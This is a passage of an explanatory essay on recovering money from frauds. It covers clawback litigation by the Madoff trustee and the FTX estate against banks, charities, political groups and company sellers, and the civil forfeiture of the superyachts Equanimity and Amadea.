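Generation Resources developed wind farms in Pennsylvania and had a right to payment from a buyer, Edison Capital. Its insiders transferred that right to two new companies. One of the companies sued Edison, won about $9 million, and used some of the cash to pay its law firms. The bankruptcy trustee of Generation Resources said he had recovered none of this money, so he sued the lawyers. In 2020 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected his claim. The judges reasoned that the insiders had transferred the right to payment, and the law firms had received only cash. The trustee could have pursued the firms if the company had signed over the right itself.

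Less than six months later, a bankruptcy judge in Texas took the opposite view in Giant Gray, holding that the initial transfer must involve the debtor's property but that later ones need not. Hollander and Sabatino criticize the Tenth Circuit's reading because it protects even people who knowingly deal with the recipient of a fraudulent transfer, as long as the recipient has sold the property first. The criticism seems right. Under the Tenth Circuit's reading, a wrongdoer's accomplice could exchange the property once and then pay the proceeds to anyone he liked, and the trustee could recover only from the accomplice.

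The money in the Madoff chains was cash from beginning to end, and cash is hard to trace once it is mixed with other cash. Suppose a feeder fund's account holds $60 from Madoff and $40 from new subscribers, and the fund pays a bank $50. If Madoff's money left first, the bank received $50 of it. If the subscribers' money left first, the bank received $10 of Madoff's money, and if the two left in proportion, it received $30. The trustee's claim could therefore be five times larger under one method than another, even before considering whether the bank acted honestly.

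The court has not yet chosen a method for tracing the cash. On 29 April, the judge said it was too early for a hearing on the question, which affects billions of dollars in claims against more than two dozen parties (Archer, 2026, *Judge Holds Off Hearing On Madoff Cash Tracing Methods*).

### What a bank should have noticed

A bank that redeemed its shares gave them up in exchange for the money, so of the two parts of its defence, value should be easier to prove than good faith. The longest dispute in the Madoff case was over good faith and which side had to raise it.

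The bankruptcy court initially sided with the trustee. Between 2009 and 2011, several defendants asked it to dismiss his complaints because he had not shown that they acted in bad faith. The judge refused, holding that good faith was a defence, so the recipients had to prove it at trial and the trustee did not have to disprove it in advance.

Hundreds of defendants then asked the federal district court, which sits above the bankruptcy court, to take over questions like this one. In April 2014, Judge Jed Rakoff changed both parts of the law. A recipient now lacked good faith only if it actually knew of the fraud or was wilfully blind, meaning it deliberately avoided confirming a fraud it thought highly probable. The trustee's complaint also had to set out specific facts showing a lack of good faith.

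Before that, courts had applied a test called inquiry notice, under which a recipient fails if it knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate, and an investigation would have uncovered the fraud. For example, a bank would probably fail this test if its analyst noticed that Madoff had reported more trades in a day than the exchange recorded and did not look into it. The same bank may well pass the wilful blindness test if the analyst was careless but never suspected a crime.

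Rakoff thought inquiry notice "unfair and unworkable" for people who invest through a stockbroker, since they have no general duty to check up on the broker. He also worried that making investors defend themselves would weaken confidence in the markets, which Congress had passed the Securities Investor Protection Act to support. These are reasonable concerns about a retired teacher with a brokerage account, but they apply less well to a bank that employs people to examine funds. Inquiry notice also does not require anyone to investigate until they know of facts that look suspicious.

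The new test was hard for the trustee to meet, because he had to describe a bank's state of mind before he could demand its files. In July 2014 Rakoff refused to let him appeal immediately. In August the trustee asked the bankruptcy court for permission to collect some evidence and then rewrite his complaints. The court put that request on hold in December while it dealt with a separate dispute over foreign transfers, and returned to it in July 2017. In June 2018 it refused him the evidence. In October 2019 it refused to let him amend his complaint against Citibank, because the facts he had did not amount to wilful blindness, and in early 2020 it did the same in two cases against ABN AMRO companies.

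When Picard lost the Citibank case, he finally had a judgment he could appeal. A second appeal concerned Legacy Capital, where the bankruptcy court had dismissed the claims that depended on good faith but kept those for fictitious profits, which even an innocent investor must return. Bankruptcy professors and a national association of trustees supported Picard, while trade associations for the banking and securities industries supported Citibank.

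The Second Circuit ruled for the trustee on 30 August 2021. It restored the inquiry notice standard and held that recipients must raise and prove their own good faith. The decision returned the law to roughly the position the bankruptcy judge had taken in 2011. The Supreme Court declined to hear Citibank's appeal in February 2022.

The question took almost eight years to resolve after Rakoff's ruling. The Second Circuit decided the Citibank appeal less than fifteen months after accepting it. The trustee spent the other years trying to meet a test that the appeals court later threw out. An immediate appeal in 2014 might have resolved the matter by 2016.

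### Money paid abroad

Many of the recipients were foreign banks and funds, and many of the payments to them came from other foreign parties. In July 2014, about two months after his ruling on good faith, Rakoff held that section 550 does not apply outside the United States, so the trustee would have to show that each later transfer was domestic. He added that even if the section did apply abroad, American courts should respect foreign proceedings and stay out of cases where the feeder fund was in liquidation in another country. The Fairfield funds were in liquidation in the British Virgin Islands, so this second ground threatened many of the trustee's suits.

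The bankruptcy court applied the ruling in November 2016, dismissing about 70 of the trustee's suits entirely and about 20 more in part.

In February 2019 the Second Circuit reversed. It reasoned that the law is aimed at the debtor's original transfer, which drained the estate, and that Madoff had made his transfers from New York, so it did not matter where the money went next. The court also held that a foreign liquidation was no reason to dismiss the trustee's claims. Some defendants, led by HSBC, asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, and it declined in June 2020.

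The question of foreign transfers took nearly six years, most of which overlapped with the argument about good faith. The two were linked because the bankruptcy court would not consider the trustee's request to rewrite his complaints until the question of foreign transfers was answered. Together they lasted from April 2014 to February 2022.

In December 2010, the trustee sued the London company of Nomura, the Japanese bank, for about $35 million, a fairly small claim. The court dismissed the case in March 2017, but it was revived in June 2020. The trustee filed a new complaint in 2022, after the good-faith question had been answered, and the judge denied Nomura's motion to dismiss it in April 2023. By then, more than twelve years after the trustee first sued, the two sides had not begun to exchange evidence.

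The 2019 decision allows the trustee to sue foreign recipients in New York, but he may still have trouble collecting from them. International banks with business in New York have property there that a court can seize, and they have a reputation to protect. An individual abroad with no American assets has less reason to cooperate, and the trustee may need a local court to enforce his judgment. Evidence held abroad is also slow to obtain. In one case, the trustee sent formal requests to Luxembourg for documents from companies in the Swiss bank UBS. He withdrew the requests in 2023, after the companies lost their motion to dismiss and, as parties to the suit, had to answer him in New York.

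### Where the bank cases stand

Picard gives the following figures for the larger suits, with the position in April 2026.

| Recipient | Sum sought | First sued | Early ruling | Stage in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas companies | About $1 billion | 2011 | Motions to dismiss mostly failed, December 2023 and June 2024 | Exchanging documents; ruling awaited in a suit added in 2025 |
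| ABN AMRO (Ireland), formerly Fortis | About $747 million | 2010 | Motion failed, March 2023 | Preparing to question witnesses |
| Citibank | About $430 million | 2010 | Motion failed, September 2022 | Exchanging documents |
| Natixis, a French bank | About $430 million | 2010 | Motions failed, November 2023 | Exchanging documents |
| ABN AMRO Bank, now NatWest Markets | About $308 million | 2010 | Motion failed, March 2023 | Two witnesses questioned |
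| Platinum All Weather Fund and a Fortis company | About $104 million | 2012 | Motions failed, May and June 2023 | Preparing for mediation with the fund |
| Nomura | About $35 million | 2010 | Motions failed, April 2023 | Exchanging documents |
| Merrill Lynch International | At least $16 million | 2010 | Bank answered the claim, May 2023 | Mediator appointed in January |

These claims total about $3.1 billion, nearly two-thirds of the gap between the trustee's total recoveries and his customers' allowed claims. He could not collect that much even if he won every case, because he can collect only once for each transfer and some of the claims seek the same money. About $1 billion of the money that passed through the Tremont feeder funds is still missing, and the claims against the former Fortis companies and ABN AMRO Bank over those funds already come to about that amount. Citibank is also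 contesting a claim for money from a Tremont fund.

Banks have also disputed whether the original payments from Madoff's firm to the feeder funds were fraudulent transfers, which a fund that has settled has little reason to do. Citibank argued that a $300 million payment from the firm to a Tremont fund could not be a fraudulent transfer because it had not depleted the estate. In March 2024 the district court refused to hear an early appeal on this point, but Citibank can still raise it later.

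Other suits have moved more slowly. The trustee sued the Spanish bank Banco Bilbao Vizcaya Argentaria on 8 December 2010. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed some of his claims in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. The judge approved a timetable for the rest on 21 July 2026, more than fifteen years after the suit began.

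Several defendants have agreed to settle. The trustee asked the court to approve a deal with Barclays Bank (Suisse) and two other defendants in a *Motion for Entry of Order* (2026), and the judge approved one with Banco Itaú, a Brazilian bank, on 17 August, according to the docket published by the Madoff Recovery Initiative. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority settled for $75.5 million, about a quarter of the original $300 million claim. The Madoff Trustee's *Motion for Entry of Order Approving Settlement Agreement* says that the bankruptcy court dismissed $100 million of that claim in September 2024, after the fund had won an appeal, so the settlement was about 38% of what was left. One settlement is weak evidence for the others, since each recipient knew different things about Madoff, but it suggests that the $3.1 billion will shrink considerably.

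Delay also favours the defendants because witnesses forget, staff leave, and banks replace their computer systems. In a suit listed on the docket under RBC-BIL, the court has scheduled a hearing for 21 October 2026 on a request for sanctions under the federal rule on lost electronic records.

### The Sage family

The Sages were direct customers of Madoff's firm rather than investors in a feeder fund, but the trustee still needed a second round of litigation. The trial ran from January to early February 2022, and a $16.88 million judgment followed in April. Malcolm Sage, Martin Sage and Ann Passer Sage owe $13.51 million of it together with a business called Sage Associates, and $3.37 million together with another called Sage Realty. Everyone who owes a part of the judgment is liable for that whole part, so the trustee can collect it from whichever of them has money.

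The trustee nevertheless sued again, over money that he says the two businesses passed on to individuals. Section 550 gives a trustee one year after a court undoes the original transfer to sue later recipients. He filed three suits on 19 April 2023, exactly one year after the judge finalised the judgment. The defendants were the same three relatives and two people whom the judgment did not name, Sybil Sage and Lynne Florio. Someone who receives money from a family business without giving anything in return has no complete defence, even if she acted honestly, unless the money had already passed through someone who gave something for it.

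Malcolm Sage and Lynne Florio are the only defendants still contesting the case. The judge dismissed part of the claim against them in October 2023 and let the rest proceed. Their lawyers withdrew in August 2024, and the judge paused the exchange of evidence so that Sage and Florio could look for new ones, eventually extending the pause until May 2025. They found none and now represent themselves.

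In July 2025 they asked the district court to set aside the entire 2022 judgment. The court refused in October, and again in November when they asked it to reconsider. They have appealed. In February 2026 the trustee asked to amend his complaint. The request was still pending before the bankruptcy judge at the end of April, more than four years after the trial and more than seventeen years after Madoff's arrest.

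## FTX's donations, company stakes and property

In 2019 Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX, an exchange where people traded cryptocurrency. He also controlled a trading firm, Alameda Research, that could draw on FTX customers' deposits. Madoff's money had mostly gone to other investors, who could only give back cash, but Bankman-Fried and his colleagues used much of the deposits to buy shares, start-ups, houses and advertising, and to fund political campaigns and charities. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw, FTX could not pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried a year later, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

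John Ray, the insolvency specialist who replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive, used a trustee's powers on the creditors' behalf because FTX had no outside trustee. The FTX Recovery Trust took over from him when the repayment plan came into force in January 2025. Lawyers use "the estate" to mean both the assets and whoever is managing them.

Picard had to sue for nearly everything he collected, but Ray found that FTX and Alameda still held large amounts of cryptocurrency, cash and shares, so most of his work was selling assets.

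### Shares in Anthropic and Robinhood

In 2021 and 2022 Alameda paid about $500 million for a stake of roughly 8% in Anthropic, an AI company. The estate had no reason to demand the money back, because the shares were soon worth more than Alameda had paid. It sold about two-thirds of them in March 2024 for $884 million, with an Abu Dhabi state investor as the largest buyer. It sold the rest within a few months for about $450 million.

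The estate therefore made a profit of more than $800 million, but the buyers did far better. In February 2026 Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion, more than twenty times the valuation implied by the estate's sale, although new shares had diluted existing holders' stakes. Selling was defensible in 2024, even if it looks expensive now, because customers' claims were fixed in dollars. Customers would have borne much of the loss if the price had fallen and might have received only part of any gain.

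Anthropic kept the $500 million from the original share purchase after the sale, and could spend it on staff and computing. A court can transfer shares to a new owner but cannot undo what the company built with the first owner's money.

Bankman-Fried and a colleague also bought about 7.6% of the stockbroker Robinhood in 2022 for some $648 million, mostly with money borrowed from Alameda. Several parties claimed the shares, including FTX, Bankman-Fried and BlockFi, a bankrupt lender to which his holding company had pledged them. Prosecutors seized them in January 2023 as proceeds of the fraud, and that September Robinhood bought them back from the government for $606 million. By the summer of 2025 the shares would have been worth more than $5 billion, a gain that went to Robinhood's remaining shareholders.

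| What FTX or its founder bought | Price paid | Later sale or offer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stake | About $500 million | About $1.34 billion, 2024 |
| Robinhood shares | About $648 million | $606 million, 2023 |
| Stake in Mysten Labs, a blockchain developer | About $101 million | About $96 million, 2023 |
| Embed, a stockbroking software firm | About $220 million | Highest offer about $1 million, 2023 |
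| Good Luck Games, a video game studio | $25 million | Offer of $1.4 million |

Shares in a company that other investors want are among the easiest of a wrongdoer's purchases to recover, because they keep a market price and nobody has to prove that the seller behaved badly.

### Companies bought for too much

The estate sued the people who had sold Embed to FTX, arguing that Bankman-Fried had bought the company to make his business look profitable. But in October 2024 the judge found that the estate's own account suggested legitimate reasons for the purchase. The Delaware bankruptcy court's *Memorandum Opinion and Orders on Motions to Dismiss* dismissed some claims and let others continue.

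Good Luck Games belonged to a group that included a childhood friend of Bankman-Fried. *Not just one bad apple*, White's newsletter article on the suits the estate filed in November 2024, reports that the company's only product was a game that never left testing. The friend later offered $1.4 million for the rights. In July 2025 the court dismissed two of the estate's claims against the sellers but left the estate free to plead them again (*Memorandum Order Dismissing Counts Four and Five of the Complaint Without Prejudice*).

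Alameda spent far more on Genesis Digital Assets, a bitcoin mining company based in Dubai, paying $1.15 billion for shares between August 2021 and April 2022. The estate sued Genesis and its two founders in September 2025, alleging that most of the money came from customer deposits, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust Sues Crypto Miner Genesis Digital Over $1.15 Billion* (2025). Genesis objected that it had no offices in the United States and should not have to defend itself there. On 15 June 2026 the estate dropped every claim "with prejudice", meaning that it cannot bring them again. It gave no reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust Drops $1.15 Billion Lawsuit Against Genesis Digital* (2026).

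Three days earlier SWI Group, an investment company listed in Amsterdam, had paid $500 million for its first stake in Genesis, according to *Max-Hervé George Found the Gold in FTX's Bitcoin Miner* (International Business Times, 2026), a contributed article that flatters the buyer. SWI may have bought the estate's own shares or paid it to drop its claims. If so, creditors got back something substantial, but this is a guess based on the timing. SWI now wants to turn Genesis's 18 sites into AI data centres, and in October it raised about $900 million to do so.

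### Buying out Binance

The largest open suit concerns Binance, a rival exchange. Binance and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, bought 20% of FTX in 2019 for $18.3 million, and together with two executives they later bought 18.4% of FTX's American sister company for two dollars. In July 2021 Bankman-Fried bought them all out with cryptocurrency that the parties valued at about $1.76 billion. The estate alleges that his colleague Caroline Ellison warned him that Alameda could not afford the deal, and that he told Alameda to take about $1 billion from customer deposits.

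In July 2026 Judge Karen Owens of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware let this claim go forward against Binance and Zhao, but not against the two executives, who had received none of the money (*Opinion and Order Regarding Defendants' Motions to Dismiss the Complaint*). At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling gives little indication of who will win.

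Binance argued that the deal had taken place abroad. Owens followed the Second Circuit's approach in the Madoff cases, which depends on where the debtor made the transfer and not on where the recipient was. She found it enough at this stage that Alameda's parent was a Delaware company and that an American firm hosted Binance's website, but she may decide differently once she has seen the evidence.

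Binance also invoked the safe harbour for securities payments, which had protected many of Madoff's customers. To use it, Binance must show that Alameda was a "financial participant", a firm with very large positions in certain financial contracts. Owens found Binance's evidence, a slide presentation listing $631 million of Alameda's investments, too vague. Even if Binance later proves that Alameda qualified, the estate can still pursue a claim based on intent to defraud, because the buyout took place sixteen months before the bankruptcy, within the two-year limit for such claims.

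The parties also disagree about value. The estate says that FTX and its sister company were insolvent, so the shares it got back were worthless, while Binance says it received the market price. Both could be right, since the market did not know about the shortfall in FTX's accounts. Much may depend on the rule a Texas court applied to Stanford's commercials, which considers value from the seller's perspective as well as the creditors'.

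Owens dismissed the estate's other claim, that Zhao's misleading tweets in November 2022 had destroyed FTX. The estate brought that claim in FTX's place, and courts refuse to settle disputes between wrongdoers when the plaintiff's fraud caused most of the loss. The clawback claim avoids this problem because it belongs to the creditors.

According to the estate, Bankman-Fried wanted the buyout to make FTX look strong, and he told a reporter that Alameda had paid for it with profits from a good year. FTX continued to look very profitable for more than a year after the buyout. Full repayment by Binance would not undo the deception of customers who deposited money during that time, but it would get them more from the estate.

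### Houses and accounts in other people's names

FTX spent roughly $250 million on property in the Bahamas, where it had moved its headquarters, including a $30 million penthouse in which Bankman-Fried and several colleagues lived. Recovering the property was difficult because a Bahamian court had appointed its own liquidators for FTX's local company, and they and Ray both claimed control. The two sides settled in December 2023, and the Bahamian liquidators took charge of selling the property for the benefit of both companies' customers.

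One house, worth $16.4 million, was in the names of Bankman-Fried's parents, two law professors at Stanford. In September 2023 the estate sued them to recover the house and a $10 million gift. They had said they were already trying to return the house.

Money held on foreign exchanges under borrowed names has been harder to collect. White reports that Alameda had $53.4 million on the Korean exchange Upbit in an account belonging to an employee's father, which it used to hide its trading. She lists several other exchanges that refused to release balances, sometimes because they had their own claims against FTX. Alameda had also put about $80 million into a lending project called Vires, whose managers then limited withdrawals to $1,000 a day, so withdrawing it all would have taken more than 200 years.

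### Gifts to charities

A gift is the easiest transfer to undo, because a charity that gave nothing in exchange has no defence, even if it was innocent. American law protects some charitable gifts from clawback, but only if the donor is an individual, not a company.

FTX's charitable arm gave Goodly Labs, a nonprofit working on AI, $500,000 in March 2022 and $185,000 that October, less than a month before the collapse. Goodly asked the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware to dismiss the estate's suit. Judge Owens mostly refused in February 2026, in the *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*.

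Goodly's best argument was that the gifts came from the charitable arm, which was not one of the bankrupt companies. Owens treated them as FTX's own because, on the facts alleged, the same few people controlled everything and the money had passed from FTX through the charity to Goodly within a day. Goodly also argued that the gifts had nothing to do with the fraud. Owens thought it easy to see how a reputation for generosity could hide the fraud and attract investors, whose money Bankman-Fried needed to cover the shortfall in his accounts.

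She did dismiss a claim for unjust enrichment, an older remedy that usually requires the recipient to have done something wrong, because the estate had not suggested that Goodly knew anything. Goodly's innocence did not defeat the clawback claim, so it may still have to repay the full $685,000.

The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning and had close links to people working on AI safety, raised the same objection about ownership. The estate sued it and the related organisation Lightcone in May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's docket for *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *FTX Donation Clawback Lawsuit Must Be Tossed, Nonprofit Says* gives the sum at stake as $5 million. The Goodly ruling makes the objection look weak, at least where the money moved as quickly as it did in that case.

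Many recipients agreed to return FTX's money without waiting to be sued. Effective Ventures, a group of charities in the effective altruism movement, agreed to pay $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Stanford University promised to return $5.5 million, and the Metropolitan Museum of Art returned $550,000. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, said soon after the collapse that it would return its $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers. Keeping the money would have been embarrassing for these organisations as well as legally risky.

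In July 2023, the estate also sued the FTX Foundation, a life sciences fund of Bankman-Fried's and several biotechnology companies. It argued that he had paid them for his own "personal aggrandizement" (The Block, *FTX administrators file to recover $71M*, 2023).

The FTX estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring such claims, so it filed more than thirty suits within a few days in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, advised grantees that they were probably safe if the estate had neither sued them by then nor got them to sign an agreement pausing the deadline. Genesis had presumably signed one, since the estate sued it ten months later. A small charity that had spent its grant and heard nothing could therefore stop worrying much sooner than Madoff's investors, who had to wait many years.

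The estate has pursued even modest sums. When a former employee, Ross Rheingans-Yoo, wanted $650,000 of the bonus that FTX owed him to go to the nonprofit 1Day Sooner, the estate objected. In January 2026 Owens found no credible basis for the objection (Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group* (2026)), and the estate appealed two days later (Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026)). Much of this litigation seems unlikely to benefit creditors. The Goodly suit took almost sixteen months to survive a first challenge, and legal fees will use up much of anything it recovers.

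### Campaign money after the election

Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried had used more than $100 million of customers' money for political contributions before the 2022 midterm elections. Much of it went through colleagues so he could support Republicans without the public noticing. In early 2023 the estate wrote to recipients asking for the money back.

White reports that some recipients returned the money, while others kept it or had already spent it. The estate sued several of those who had not returned it. The largest gift she lists is $15.5 million to One Nation, which supports Republican causes, followed by $3.5 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, which backs Republican Senate candidates. Like the charities, these groups gave nothing in return that a creditor could sell, and a group that claimed to have given favours in return would be admitting to more serious wrongdoing.

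Americans voted on 8 November 2022, three days before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Recipients had spent all the FTX money donated for that election on advertisements and staff before anyone could ask for it back. A group that repays its donation in 2024 has less to spend on its next campaign, but the candidates it helped elect in 2022 keep their seats.

It is less clear how much influence the money bought. White quotes a spreadsheet in which a group run by Bankman-Fried's brother boasted that several dozen candidates "are in congress and owe us favors". But people who owed Bankman-Fried favours had good reason not to return them after his arrest, and Congress never passed the cryptocurrency bill he had lobbied for. Some candidates his money supported also lost. A group he funded spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, who ran for Congress in Oregon on preventing pandemics and was beaten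 in the primary.

Bankman-Fried got meetings with legislators and a reputation as a responsible figure in a disreputable industry, at a time when both helped him attract deposits. A disgraced donor loses the benefits that depend on a recipient's continuing goodwill, but the effects of votes and investments made while that goodwill lasted remain, even if he no longer benefits from them.

### Sponsorship and advisers' fees

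FTX paid the quarterback Tom Brady and the basketball player Stephen Curry to promote it, partly in its own shares, and in 2021 it agreed to pay $135 million over 19 years to put its name on Miami's basketball arena. Bankruptcy law lets an estate reject contracts that still have years to run, so Ray could stop the future payments. A judge ended the Miami deal in January 2023.

Payments already made are harder to recover than gifts because an athlete who films a commercial at the going rate has given value, as Golf Channel did. Delaware judges have been willing to find fraudulent intent behind such contracts. Owens cites a 2023 case in which a company hired an expensive partner partly to persuade investors that it could afford one. But proving the payer's intent would not be enough to recover money from an athlete who acted in good faith, and the estate would still have to argue about what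 the endorsement was worth.

FTX's customers also sued celebrities directly for promoting the exchange. A federal judge in Florida dismissed most of those claims in May 2025, although the former basketball player Shaquille O'Neal agreed to pay $1.8 million to settle.

The estate has sued to recover fees that FTX paid the marketing consultant Neil Patel and his company for work that seems not to have been done. FTX paid them $30.8 million. By White's account of the complaint, $14.8 million of that was for spending four months looking for another consultant and never finding one. Patel also allegedly billed several FTX companies for the same work and sent invoices after FTX had fired him. If the estate can prove this, Patel gave little value for the money, and recovering it is almost as simple as recovering a gift. If he can show that he did real work at ordinary rates, the estate may recover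 only the excess.

The claims against Patel, which appear in the Delaware court's *Memorandum Order on Motion to Dismiss*, are more varied than those against Goodly. They include allegations that he helped FTX's managers breach their duties and that, shortly before the bankruptcy, he received payments that put him ahead of other creditors. The claim over those payments does not depend on the quality of his work.

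### Repayment at November 2022 prices

FTX's customers have done much better than most victims of fraud. The estate made its first payments in February 2025, a little over two years after the collapse. In March 2026 FTX (2026) announced a $2.2 billion distribution that brought customers of the main exchange to 96% of their claims, and American customers and general creditors to 100%. According to a later statement from FTX (2026), a further $900 million on 31 July brought customers to 105% and general creditors to 103%. People with claims of up to $50,000 had received 120%. The amounts above 100% are interest.

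In 2024 the estate forecast that it would collect between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion. By early 2025 lawyers and other advisers had received nearly $1 billion, or about 6 or 7 cents for each dollar of that forecast, compared with 18 cents in the Madoff case. Selling tokens and shares costs less than suing hundreds of recipients. A strong recovery in cryptocurrency prices between 2022 and 2024 also added much to the total. Some money has yet to be paid out, and in May 2026 FTX (2026) asked the court to let it cut the reserve for disputed claims from $2.4 billion to $1.8 billion.

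The percentages refer to dollar values on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the court valued a bitcoin at $16,871 on that date. A customer with 10 bitcoin on the exchange had a claim for $168,710, and at 105% he has received about $177,000. Bitcoin traded above $100,000 in May 2025, when the estate made its largest payment, so the full sum would have bought fewer than two coins. A customer who held dollars on the exchange got all of them back with interest.

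Bankruptcy law fixes the value of claims at the filing date so that creditors with different assets can share one pool. A customer whose coins had fallen in price since then would have gained from the rule. FTX had almost none of the bitcoin its customers thought they owned, so the estate could not have returned the coins. But "repaid in full" poorly describes a customer who deposited ten bitcoin and can now buy about one and a half with the payout.

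Bankman-Fried's lawyers argued at his sentencing that customers would lose nothing. Judge Lewis Kaplan rejected this, comparing Bankman-Fried to a thief who gambles his loot in Las Vegas, wins, and expects a shorter sentence. Kaplan also ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion to the government, separately from the estate's payments. An appeals court has upheld the forfeiture. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) reports that he asked the Supreme Court on 10 September to hear his case, still arguing that he had surrendered assets to repay customers.

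## Two seized yachts, the Equanimity and the Amadea

Most of the assets that FTX's estate recovered, such as shares and tokens, were easy to sell. Large physical goods take more work, because the authorities have to find them, bring them to a place where a cooperative court has jurisdiction, maintain them, and win a lawsuit over them.

The superyacht Equanimity belonged to Low Taek Jho, a Malaysian financier known as Jho Low. American prosecutors say he paid for it with money stolen from 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund. They say the Amadea, also a superyacht, belonged to Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire and senator under American sanctions. Neither man was bankrupt, so no trustee could pursue the yachts for creditors. The US government started with civil forfeiture in both cases.

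### A lawsuit against a boat

A civil forfeiture suit decides who owns the property, and the decision binds everyone who might ever claim it, not just two parties (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). The property itself is the defendant, so the Amadea case is titled *United States v. The M/Y Amadea*, and the complaint names the yacht's lifeboats and stores as part of the defendant.

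A contested case usually runs as follows:

1. A judge issues a warrant and officers seize the property.
2. Prosecutors file a complaint that describes an offence and the property's connection with it, and they publish a notice.
3. Anyone who wants the property back files a claim, and must show a real stake in it. Lawyers call this standing.
4. If no claimant with standing remains, the judge gives the government the property by default. Otherwise the government has to prove the connection on the balance of probabilities.
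5. A claimant can still keep the property by proving that he is an innocent owner.

The government can take property through forfeiture without convicting anyone or even catching the owner, but it needs the property itself or the help of a country that has it.

The most familiar way for prosecutors to connect property to a crime is to trace stolen money through bank records. If a thief buys a 10 million boat with 6 million in stolen money and 4 million of his own, tracing normally gives the state 60% of the boat. The money-laundering statutes also let the state take property "involved in" a laundering transaction, which can mean the whole boat, including the part he paid for with his own money. The case against the Equanimity depended on tracing, and the case against the Amadea mainly on money laundering.

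### Title from the day of the crime

Under American law, the state's title to forfeitable property dates from the offence, not the judgment. Suppose a thief buys a boat with stolen money in March and gives it to his sister in April, and a court orders its forfeiture two years later. The law treats the boat as the state's since March, so the thief did not own it when he gave it away. A trustee can usually recover only transfers made within the reach-back period, but this rule has no such limit. The government only has to sue within five years of discovering the offence or two years of discovering the property's part in it, whichever is later.

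Under a literal reading of the rule, a stranger who had paid the thief a fair price would also lose the property. The innocent-owner defence prevents this by letting someone who acquired the property after the offence keep it if they gave value for it and had no reason to think it was subject to forfeiture.

The defence once covered gifts as well. In 1993 the Supreme Court let a New Jersey woman raise it to protect a house she had bought with a gift of about $240,000 from her boyfriend, which the government said was drug money. Congress changed the law in 2000, and now even an innocent recipient of a gift generally has no defence, apart from some protection for a family home. So the thief's sister loses the boat, just as the fraudster's friends in the earlier example had to return their gifts.

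To keep the property, a person who already owned it when somebody else misused it must show that he didn't know about the misuse or did what he reasonably could to stop it. This protection exists only because Congress provided it. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require an innocent-owner defence, so a Michigan woman lost her half of a car in which her husband had met a prostitute.

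The statute also excludes the wrongdoer's ordinary creditors from counting as owners of his boat, along with any nominee who has no control over it. The nominee exclusion is aimed at straw owners.

### Taking something else instead

A civil forfeiture suit targets specific property, so it can't recover a boat that has sunk or money that was spent on holidays. Criminal forfeiture is part of a convicted defendant's sentence and can reach his other property. If he has spent the proceeds, passed them to someone else, moved them abroad or mixed them with other money, the court can take other property of his up to the same value, known as substitute assets. A fraudster who spent a million on wages and electricity can lose a house he inherited honestly. The forfeiture order against Bankman-Fried works on a similar principle, since nobody expects to find the whole sum in any particular account.

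Substitute assets therefore answer part of the objection that spent money is safe, but only while the wrongdoer has something left to take.

The Supreme Court limited the government's forfeiture power in *Honeycutt v. United States* (2017). Prosecutors wanted $69,752 from a man who managed sales at his brother's hardware store, which sold large amounts of an iodine product that customers used to make methamphetamine. The brother had received the profits, and the Court refused to make the employee forfeit money he never obtained. Prosecutors therefore cannot choose the richest member of a conspiracy and collect the whole sum from him, at least under the drug statute at issue.

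*Luis v. United States* (2016) concerned a woman accused of a $45 million health-care fraud who had only about $2 million left, none of it from the crime. The Court held that the government could not freeze untainted money before trial if she needed it to pay her lawyers. A defendant can therefore keep spending some of her wealth between exposure and conviction.

The right to a jury may impose a third limit. Judges currently decide the facts behind a criminal forfeiture themselves. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), a conservative legal group, has asked the Supreme Court to overrule the 1995 decision that allows this (WLF, *Mizrahi v. United States*, 2026).

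American prosecutors could not pursue substitute assets in the yacht cases because that requires a conviction. They indicted Low in 2018, but he has never appeared in court, and Kerimov has not stood trial in the United States either. The authorities therefore had to seize the yachts themselves rather than other property of equal value.

### The Equanimity's fourteen months

Low took delivery of the roughly 91-metre Equanimity in 2014. Prosecutors said they had traced more than $250 million of 1MDB money into it, and in June 2017 they added it to a series of civil forfeiture suits in California. The yacht stayed in Asian waters.

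On 28 February 2018 Indonesian police boarded the Equanimity off Bali at the FBI's request. A Jakarta court ruled the seizure invalid in April, and the police had to detain the yacht again that summer after the United States formally requested legal assistance.

Najib Razak, the prime minister who had set up 1MDB, lost Malaysia's general election in May 2018. His government had shown little interest in recovering the money, but the next government asked for the Equanimity, and Indonesia handed it over in August.

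The American suit never led to the forfeiture of the Equanimity. Instead, 1MDB and the Malaysian government sued the yacht in Malaysia's admiralty court, where a ship can be the defendant, much as in a forfeiture case. Nobody contested the suit, and the court ruled for the plaintiffs within a few months. The government advertised the yacht with a valuation of $130 million, but it did not sell in a first round of bidding at the end of 2018. In April 2019 the casino company Genting Malaysia bought it for $126 million, about half of what Low had paid.

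| | Equanimity | Amadea |
|---|---|---|
| Price the alleged owner paid | About $250 million | €225 million, or about $260 million |
| First detained | February 2018 | Spring 2022 |
| Sold | April 2019 | September 2025 |
| Sale price | $126 million | $187 million |
| Sale price as a share of price paid | About 50% | About 72% |
| Who contested the case | Nobody, in Malaysia | The registered owner |

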